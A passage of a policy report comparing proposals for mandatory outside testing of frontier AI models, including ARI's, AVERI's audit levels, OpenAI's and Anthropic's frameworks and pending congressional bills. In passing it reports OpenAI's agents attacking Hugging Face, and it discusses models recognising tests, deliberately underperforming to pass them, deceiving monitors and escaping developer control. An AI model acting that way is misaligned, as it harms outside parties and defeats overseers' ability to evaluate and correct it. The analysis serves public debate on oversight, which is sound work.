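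ARI asked the White House to cover developers instead of individual models. A model's capabilities depend partly on the software and tools around it and on how much computing power it uses, so a threshold based on the model alone soon goes out of date. ARI suggested covering any developer that had spent $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned $500 million a year from AI. The proposal would count affiliated companies together, so that a developer couldn't avoid coverage by splitting itself up.

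By August ARI had changed the threshold. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) covers a developer only if it has spent $100 million on training in the past year and has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. The May letter might have covered the developer of the hypothetical model M, but the August plan would not cover it until it began training M's successor. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capability.

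ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* gives six minimum conditions for a federal law:

- Developers alone must not set the safety standards.
- The standards must be mandatory, with a government agency to enforce them.
- Models must pass a substantive evaluation before release.
- The law must set out a fair procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model.
- Independent examiners must verify that developers comply, and the government must do this itself until a private market develops.
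- Federal law may override state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

ARI says no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is true of the three state laws but not entirely true of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risks.

Under the August plan, examiners would check whether a developer follows its own framework and whether that framework meets the federal minimum. ARI's examiners would have to judge whether a limit of 30 points of uplift is acceptable for M, which Illinois auditors don't have to do. Private firms could eventually take over much of the first check, but ARI would never let them do the second.

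In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep Claude Fable 5 suspended.

ARI also thinks a developer should halt when the adequacy of a safeguard is disputed, until the dispute is resolved. If an examiner could start such a dispute alone, this provision would matter more than the emergency power, because the halt would have no 72-hour limit.

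ARI also wants standards that never fall below a level already set. That would stop a company from weakening its promises under pressure, but it could also preserve mistakes such as Anthropic's rushed quarterly assessments. ARI would let regulators relax a technical requirement if the public's margin of safety stayed the same, which would require someone to measure that margin.

### A review that a model can fail

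Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants reviewers to decide whether each new frontier model is safe to release. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should vet its most powerful AI before it reaches the public, as it does with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. A model that failed the review could not be released.

Sexton's best argument is that the government already decides whether some models can be released, but without rules. He cites the suspension of Fable 5, and ARI adds that the administration asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. With a statute, developers would at least know what they had to show.

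Sexton would accept either CAISI, with a much larger budget, or licensed private verifiers as the reviewer. A government agency may take years to act, and the White House could use its power over releases to punish a company. Private verifiers would be further from the White House, but they would depend on fees from developers and have more trouble getting classified information. Sexton would put a time limit on any block and make it reversible where possible.

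He doesn't define a failing result, which is the hardest part, since a score like M's 20 points is not an estimate of risk.

### AVERI's four levels of audit

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. He started from the view that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the organisation aims to make outside audits "effective and universal". AP reports that AVERI supports requiring these audits for all frontier developers.

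Part of the case for including every company is that audits cost money. If only careful companies bought them, those companies would be at a disadvantage, and the public would still face the risks from the careless ones. A serious accident at one company could also damage trust in the others.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust:

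| Level | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
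| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends level 1 audits for frontier AI generally and, soon, level 2 audits for the companies closest to the state of the art. At level 1, auditors might test a model for three weeks and otherwise rely on what the developer told them. At level 2, they would repeat some of the developer's own tests and check that the model on sale was the one they had examined. In January, the paper judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

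The audits would cover the whole company, because a favourable finding about its best-known product can be misleading. An audit of only ChatGPT, for example, would have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Irreplaceable's demand for a freeze

Irreplaceable wants a halt to all frontier development, whatever the tests find. In early December it began a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as Public Citizen and National Nurses United. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

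For anyone who accepts that figure, a test that lets development continue after a good result is a weak remedy, especially since some models can recognise tests. But a freeze would still require testing, because someone would have to decide when it was safe to start again. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, rejects the nuclear freeze as a model altogether, recalling the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of it as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

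### Outside harm and competition

The groups that want compulsory testing all argue that a developer has too little reason to prevent an accident when others suffer some of the harm. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the evaluation from which OpenAI's agents attacked it.

Suppose an audit of M costs $2 million, including the cost of delay, and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 2,000. Its expected benefit is

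$10 billion × 1/2,000 = $5 million

so the audit is worth buying. But if M's developer would have to pay only a fifth of the damage, the audit saves the developer just $1 million, and it does better to skip it.

Courts could in principle fix this by making developers pay for all the harm they cause, but a company can't pay out more than it has, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. The evidence of harm to outsiders is good for cyberattacks and much weaker for catastrophes, which Sexton concedes are "still theoretical".

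Developers also gain from speed. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that shared standards would keep cautious companies from suffering "a competitive disadvantage" (Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). They know the industry well, but they also have an interest in rules that bind their rivals.

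The same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. No law required this, just as none had required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies sometimes act cautiously even though competition discourages it.

The best-supported part of the argument is that developers choose their own tests and judge the results themselves. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user gets. System cards often left out the methods and sometimes didn't name the evaluators. Companies frequently updated their systems without letting outsiders test them again.

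That review didn't rank companies. METR and the Midas Project compared them, but mainly on what they had published. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar et al., 2025), which ARI's letter cites, found widespread safety gaps across ten language models. But those gaps may not reflect poor testing, since a developer can test a model well and still release it with weak safeguards. Tests of GPT-6 Astra provide more direct evidence, as the model looked much safer in OpenAI's own test of unauthorised actions than in UK AISI's.

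Finally, safety organisations argue that compulsory testing would remove the competitive penalty for caution, because no developer could get ahead by skipping an audit that all of them had to pay for. Aviation is a precedent. Its industry leaders pushed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft needed federal safety standards to succeed commercially.

But a duty to test equalises only the cost of testing. Suppose M's developer finds 20 points of uplift and holds M back, while a rival gets the same result and releases its model. M's developer still loses customers because it was careful. The argument from competition therefore supports a common rule on how developers must act on test results. ARI and Sexton want such a rule, and audits alone would not provide it.

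### Objections to compulsion

Some critics think the science is too young for binding rules. The White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted by the Cato Institute, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worries more narrowly about "baking detailed technical standards into law". He supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would license private verifiers, partly because it avoids this. The inconclusive biology trial and METR's trouble with its time horizons support this caution.

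ARI wants the regulator to update its standards on a fixed schedule and each developer to explain why its test methods are good enough. This would do more to address outdated methods than to resolve disagreement over how much danger is acceptable. A law could start by requiring tests where they already give clear results, as in simulated cyberattacks, and require only disclosure elsewhere.

Large companies might also influence the system to serve their own interests. Sexton, who supports compulsory review, warns that verifiers paid by the labs could become "rubber stamps for industry". Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients, and there are only a few large frontier AI companies to audit.

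ARI proposes passing fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotating verifiers and capping the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap may be hard to apply. If a verifier's only clients were six developers paying equal fees, each would supply about 17% of its revenue, so it could not meet a 10% cap.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme instead. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The protection might attract companies that fear being sued, but it would also reduce the share of the damage they would have to pay for, which was the reason M's developer skipped its audit. ARI rejects any such immunity.

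The burden on small developers is easier to limit. Congressman Scott Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it covers "only" a "handful of companies". Under ARI's plan, a $1 million audit would cost a covered developer at most 1% of its yearly training budget, though staff time and delay would add to that.

Open-weight models are more difficult. On 1 December Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, an open model that uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters at a time. If Amazon trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the usual rule of thumb gives

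6 × (5.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

or a tenth of ARI's threshold. Ergo might therefore escape the duty altogether. That spares its developer, but for open models the test before release matters more, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Brundage and colleagues mostly leave open models out of their plan.

Critics also object that an American law won't bind foreign rivals. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties don't restrain determined countries, because four more have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. That argument is about a pause or a treaty, and testing takes far less time. In cyber, a four-week test would take up at most about a quarter of the four-to-seven-month lead that UK AISI measured for closed models over open ones. The delay wouldn't grow with each new model if developers could keep working on the next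 one during the test, but it could if the law also made them wait before using models internally.

Passing a test may also give false assurance, which was one of Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in financial auditing, where the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A level 1 auditor might report only that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The report would be accurate, but customers may well remember only that the model passed. Sexton's verdict of "safe to release" is more open to this objection, although he calls it "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

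### Cars, medicines, aircraft and banks

Advocates often compare AI with products the government already regulates. ARI's president, Brad Carson, mentions carmakers, banks and drug companies. In the Senate on 2 December, Bernie Sanders cited toys and restaurants, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He pointed out that a health department would shut a restaurant that made its customers sick, but it would do so after the harm.

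The comparison with cars supports a weaker conclusion than Sexton suggests. American carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal standards, and the regulator checks some cars and can order recalls. An AI law built that way would set public standards but would not require approval before release.

Medicines and airliners need approval before use, and they resemble AI in that customers can't judge the danger for themselves and the manufacturer knows much more than anyone else. Brundage and colleagues also note that strict rules tended to follow disasters. American drug approval became mandatory after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and aviation standards rose sharply after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Advocates want to make testing compulsory before AI causes a comparable disaster. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a warning against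 leaving too much of the certification to the manufacturer, as regulators had done with Boeing.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on what counts as a failure. Aircraft engineers have a numerical target: a fault that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this from the failure rates of parts. There is no agreed equivalent limit on how much a model may add to someone's ability to cause harm, or agreed way to calculate that risk from the model's components. People also deliberately look for ways to make a model dangerous, whereas few passengers try to damage an aircraft.

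An approved medicine also has the same ingredients in every box, whereas a developer can change what an AI product does without retraining the model. Adding a tool or loosening a filter may be enough. Suppose M passes its biology test as a chatbot, and two months later its developer connects it to laboratory robots. The test measured how much M helped novices with work they did by hand, so its result would be a poor guide to what they could do with the robots.

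Banks may be a better comparison, because they also change too often for a single approval to be of much use. ARI models its examiners on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, and borrows from the reporting rules for listed companies. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their research AI does by itself, and disclose any major change within four business days. Such supervision could catch the new laboratory robots, which a one-off approval would miss, but examiners would still need the authority to make the developer disconnect them.

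## Should a test result stop a release? OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each asked Congress to require outside checks on the most capable AI models. OpenAI wanted the government to test models before release but let developers make the final decision on whether to release them. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models and to rely mostly on private evaluators to identify them. By the end of November, Anthropic had proposed two more versions of that blocking power, one much narrower than the June version and one broader.

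### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary review. OpenAI wanted Congress to start from the California, New York and Illinois laws and then add mandatory testing by CAISI. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. OpenAI proposed no date and didn't specify who would decide that CAISI was ready.

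CAISI would assess a model's abilities, its safeguards and the risk of the product as sold. It could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain how it responded, and decide for itself whether to release the model. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

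Suppose CAISI tested the hypothetical model M, confirmed its 20 points of uplift in biology, found a way past its filters and recommended stronger ones. M's developer could publish all this, reply that stronger filters would block too many legitimate biologists, and release M the same day. The public would still learn what a government tester had found, which none of the state laws provides for. If victims of an attack later sued, they could also use the finding as evidence against the developer, since OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability.

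OpenAI did propose one commercial penalty, which was that federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. As written, this seems to penalise a missing evaluation but not a bad result, so agencies could still buy M.

The deadline could weaken the testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement's effectiveness would be limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up. If five developers each released four covered models a year, and CAISI could review one model at a time in four weeks, it would finish 13 of the 20 reviews. The other seven could launch without one. A Congress or president that disliked testing could cause this by keeping CAISI small.

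If developers instead had to wait for an overdue review, a shortage of testers would stop launches, and officials could work slowly to hold up a company they disliked. Congress could compromise by allowing one short extension if CAISI had already found a specific danger and needed time to confirm it.

A test before public release would also miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI therefore wanted private assessors, certified by CAISI, to periodically examine developers' internal use of AI, their security and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government staff might do this work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers.

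### Anthropic's four grounds for action

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework about a week after OpenAI's blueprint. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on research. M exceeds the compute threshold, so the rules would apply if its developer met either financial test. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

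Developers would have to test for all four and publish summaries of the results. Every six months they would also publish a risk report that estimates the danger remaining after safeguards and covers any internal models substantially riskier than those on sale. The public version should let readers reach much the same conclusion about the overall risk as someone who has seen all the evidence. That standard may be hard to meet, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October study of the company.

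Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the most capable models, and would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. Because companies might pick lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

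Anthropic offered the power to block as a set of options and suggested that legislators could begin with a lighter version. In its fullest form, a government agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
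- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that a model on release posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying more covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

Anthropic also listed ways to limit the agency. Legislators could make it go to court for every remedy. In an emergency, temporary restrictions could take effect before a judge ruled, but they would end if the judge didn't uphold them. Legislators could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

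Under that last limit, the agency could seek a remedy if M's developer considered the remaining risk small and its evaluator called it significant. But if the evaluator agreed with the developer and only CAISI's scientists thought M was dangerous, the agency could do nothing. The private evaluator's judgment would outweigh the government's, even on biological weapons, where government testers may have classified knowledge that private ones lack. Anthropic hoped that a government agency would eventually be able to do the evaluator's job, which would largely fix this problem.

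The fourth violation could also discourage developers from being candid. A developer that reported a significant risk could face a ban that it would avoid by describing the same evidence more optimistically. Anthropic's proposal would penalise materially misleading statements, but it is hard to prove that an optimistic judgement about risk was misleading.

Another weakness is that Anthropic's framework requires evaluators to be engaged "regularly" but doesn't require a review of each model before its release. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei compared the proposal to aviation regulation, in which aircraft do pass inspections before they enter service. OpenAI's testers would have less power than Anthropic's agency, but they would usually see the model sooner.

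### How the companies reached these positions

In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024), Anthropic predicted that the law would eventually require outside testing before AI models could be widely released. The company considered its own safety policy insufficient because a single private firm controlled it. But Anthropic wasn't yet sure which standards a law should use, and it preferred a "minimal viable policy" because regulations are hard to remove once passed.

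In 2025, Anthropic mainly proposed transparency measures. It wanted the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, and it supported California's SB 53. By June 2026 it thought disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because capabilities were advancing so quickly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the thousands of serious software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found as an example. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted Trump's order, then eight days old, to go further and make testing mandatory.

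This was a few months after Anthropic withdrew its own unconditional pledge to pause. The two decisions are consistent if, as the company argued, one developer can't safely stop while its competitors continue. They also mean Anthropic was asking the government to impose a restraint it was no longer willing to impose on itself.

OpenAI moved further on testing. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan, it asked for a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, along with relief from state AI laws. In its June 2026 blueprint, it accepted a compulsory government test but wanted CAISI to make recommendations without the power to veto a release. It also still wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. On 9 September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according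 to Reuters.

The other large developers have committed to less. Google, Microsoft and xAI have voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, and Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord in September. None of these arrangements lets the government block a release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes Amodei's latest plan as more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

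### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic described the bill as an expression of the June framework. However, the bill gave the government a much narrower power to block models. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it had to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

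Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the department's whole case would be about the danger, but the wording would help the developer's lawyers.

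"Imminent" might be the hardest part to prove. M's danger depends on whether ten people a year would try to misuse it or a thousand, and M's biology trial can't show which number is right. The department might persuade a judge that the risk was imminent if the number were a thousand, but could hardly do so if it were ten. Baker Botts notes that none of the AI incidents companies had recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft is about future harm, so the lack of past harm on that scale wouldn't settle a case, but it shows that the threshold is far above the harm those incidents caused.

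The draft was also weaker on evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but they would certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. In June Anthropic had suggested licensing evaluators, rating them and assigning them at random to prevent this. The draft didn't let the department set standards for evaluators later, so tightening the rules would take another act of Congress.

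Finally, the draft would have overridden state laws such as SB 53 and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the best measures in its framework. The draft was also hard to reconcile with a letter Anthropic sent to California's governor on 15 October, the day before the leak. According to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models*, the company proposed that California let officials ask a court to block a model if testing found a serious risk. Passing the draft unchanged could have cancelled that power.

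Bullock thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in the House. Hashim, who was much more critical, praised its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it said had been "not precise enough", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

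| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outside check | CAISI test before public release, once it has the capacity | Regular review by an independent evaluator | Periodic review by an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department |
| Grounds for stopping a model | None | Missing or inadequate reviews, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold |
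| Who decides | The developer | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| State laws on the same risks | Override | Override only narrowly, and only with an equally strong federal law | Override, including state powers to suspend a model |

### Embedded evaluators and the November plan

In September, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

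Leicht, in *send them in*, argues for making this kind of oversight permanent. He imagines a few outsiders reading a company's internal messages and logs and talking to its executives. He thinks the dangerous decision may be how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. Events at OpenAI over the summer support his argument, because the company missed or failed to act on several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An outsider reading the same alerts might have pushed harder for action. But the September pledges don't give evaluators authority to stop anything, and a company could end the arrangement if it became awkward.

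On 30 November Amodei proposed putting embedded evaluators into law, as one of five principles for legislation. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out compulsory tests, and developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed.

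In six weeks, Anthropic's proposals had changed from unlicensed evaluators to licensed ones, and from overriding state laws to letting states go further. Amodei's essay is an outline, so a bill based on it would still have to define the limits.

Amodei also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model could help develop its successors. At Anthropic's recent pace of roughly one new model every 40 days, its researchers would always be working with a model about two generations old. This would deliberately slow development and give testers time to find hidden faults before they spread to the next model. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which at the same pace would usually end before the next model was ready.

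Some critics think even this plan is too permissive. Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's assumption that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If Mowshowitz is right, a developer could pass every test in the plan and still build something disastrous.

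### False alarms and missed dangers

A power to block would sometimes stop safe models, and its value depends on how often. Suppose that out of 100 models, 5 are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.) On average it flags

0.80 × 5 = 4 dangerous models, and 0.10 × 95 = 9.5 safe ones

So only about 30% of the 13.5 flagged models are dangerous, even though the test sounds fairly accurate. It also misses one dangerous model.

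Let H be the average harm avoided by blocking a dangerous model, and C the average cost of wrongly blocking a safe one. Blocking every flagged model pays if

4H > 9.5C, or H > 2.4C (approximately)

"Dangerous" usually describes a model that makes a catastrophe more likely, not one that will cause it, so this condition is harder to meet than it looks. If releasing a dangerous model adds a 1-in-20 chance of a $10 billion disaster, H is $500 million. Blocking is then worthwhile only if a wrongful block costs less than about $210 million, including what customers lose by not having the model. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, the limit falls to about $4 million, and a long block would almost never be worthwhile.

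The share of dangerous models matters just as much. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, blocking it would have to prevent more than 12 times the harm that a wrongful block causes, but if 20 were dangerous, preventing half that harm with each correct block would be enough. Nobody knows the real share, but a power to block releases that seems excessive for today's models could become sensible as more of them gain dangerous abilities.

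OpenAI's approach looks better if developers respond well to published warnings. Suppose they would voluntarily hold back three of the four dangerous models that the test flags and release all the safe ones it flags. A government block would then stop one more dangerous model but also 9.5 safe ones, so H would have to exceed 9.5C. This assumes developers can tell which warnings are real. If they ignored true and false warnings equally often, a block would still stop only 2.4 safe models for each dangerous one. The case for blocking therefore depends partly on whether companies know more about their models than the testers do, and whether they act on it when a launch is at stake. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that they do, but only one case.

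Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%. But a model that recognised the test and hid its abilities would also pass. The UK AI Security Institute has argued that the science is too young for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe, although it thinks they give companies a reason to improve. OpenAI's design fits that view well, as does a law that treats a bad result as grounds for stopping a model but never treats a good one as proof of safety.

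### Who should have the last word

OpenAI's blueprint says that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, but it would let each company decide whether its own model is safe enough to sell. OpenAI could defend this by saying that Congress would be setting the rules, and that published findings would let voters, customers and courts hold a careless company responsible. A government veto might weaken that responsibility, since a developer whose approved model caused a disaster would point to the approval in its defense. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to prevent this by opposing legal immunity for developers that comply.

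But publication and lawsuits work slowly. If M gave an attacker real help, a critical news story about the developer's decision might come too late, and if the weights were open, the release couldn't be reversed. Common Dreams reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that fail independent tests. Probably the best reason to give someone outside the company the final decision is that the people a release might harm have no vote in the company.

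The main argument against a veto is that a government might misuse it. Anthropic had reason to worry after its dispute with the Pentagon, and the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after Axios reported on the June framework. Under the strictest version of the framework, the department could have suspended access only after one of the four violations. The report by Amazon's researchers probably wouldn't have counted, because Amazon wasn't Anthropic's appointed evaluator.

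In a real emergency, that protection would force officials to wait until the developer or its evaluator agreed that the danger was significant. A safer rule might let anyone supply the evidence but require a judge to examine it promptly. Officials still couldn't act on a grudge alone, and the government wouldn't have to depend on an evaluator chosen by the developer.

The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's proposal would protect it from a veto and from a variety of state laws. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about the rules being enforced against it than about a government too weak to enforce them on everyone. Lawfare recommended some scepticism towards an earlier Amodei essay on AI's risks because he has so much money at stake. In 2024 Anthropic itself warned that large AI companies could capture regulation, and that costly rules tend to favour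 firms that can afford to comply.

The companies' interest in these rules does not make their proposals wrong, and some provisions would burden the companies themselves. OpenAI would have to publish unflattering government findings about its own models. Anthropic's financial thresholds would cover Anthropic while sparing most start-ups, and its June framework would let evaluators criticise it publicly. The October draft is harder to defend on these grounds because its changes to the June text's blocking standard, evaluator qualifications and state powers all made a large developer's position safer.

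### Delay, restricted access, safeguards and court orders

Legislators could choose from several measures between a recommendation and a permanent ban. These would reduce the harm from a false alarm while keeping some of a ban's protection.

A delay is useful if testers do something with the time. In 2024 Anthropic proposed a quick, automated test that would err on the side of flagging models, followed by a more thorough test of those it flagged. Suppose the quick test catches 95% of the dangerous models in the example but wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones. That sends about 33 models to the second test. If that test confirms 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly confirms 10% of the safe ones, the result is

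0.95 × 0.90 × 5 ≈ 4.3 dangerous models blocked, and 0.30 × 0.10 × 95 ≈ 2.9 safe ones

The single test blocked 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so the two-stage version would catch slightly more dangerous models and wrongly block far fewer safe ones. However, it would delay about a third of all models and require expensive expert testing. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a model that deliberately underperformed in both would get through.

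A law could also require a developer to restrict access when a test crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with Astra's strongest cyber functions. Defenders would keep much of the benefit, so a mistaken restriction would do less harm than a mistaken block on all access. Restricting access works better against cyber dangers than against the danger of a model ignoring instructions, because an unreliable agent can cause damage even when a vetted customer is using it.

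An agency could also make release depend on better safeguards. For M, it could require new filters and let the developer launch if testers failed to break them within a set number of hours. Fable 5 returned to the market in roughly this way. Such a condition is fairer to the developer, who knows what would end the restriction. It is less useful for a capability that no filter can contain, or for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

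Anthropic favoured similarly limited measures in its letter to Newsom. It opposed requiring a kill switch that would shut down a whole model, and preferred to stop the agent causing trouble or cut off the customer misusing the model. For a single misbehaving agent, this is clearly better than disconnecting millions of users. But if 700 agents attack another company at once, as happened at Hugging Face, a developer might not be able to find and stop each one quickly enough, so it would probably need the whole-model kill switch as well.

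A court order can enforce any of these measures. The judge could delay a release, limit the model to certain users, or allow its release with conditions, and the developer could see the evidence and answer it. But judges aren't specialists in AI and would have to choose between the two sides' experts. Congress could let them appoint a neutral technical adviser, and it could set a lower standard of proof for the agency when it seeks a two-week restriction than when it seeks an indefinite one. The October draft's requirement that mass casualties be imminent might be reasonable for shutting down a widely used model, but it is strict for keeping an unreleased one off the market while testers repeat an alarming experiment.

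## Testing bills in Congress

Three bills introduced since September 2025 would require developers of the most capable AI models to submit to outside review, each with different reviewers. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would assign the reviews to the Energy Department. The FRONTIER Act in the House would rely mainly on private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, and a second House bill would rely on the NSA. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, and leading senators were still working on their own plans, which had no legislative text.

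### A testing programme at the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI. The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes the invented model M but includes its successor. Developers would have to take part and give officials whatever they asked for, including the model's code, training data and weights. This duty would begin once a developer takes steps to start a training run, long before it has a product to sell.

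A developer that failed to do either of these things could not release its model, even as a free download, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The ban would not cover use inside the company.

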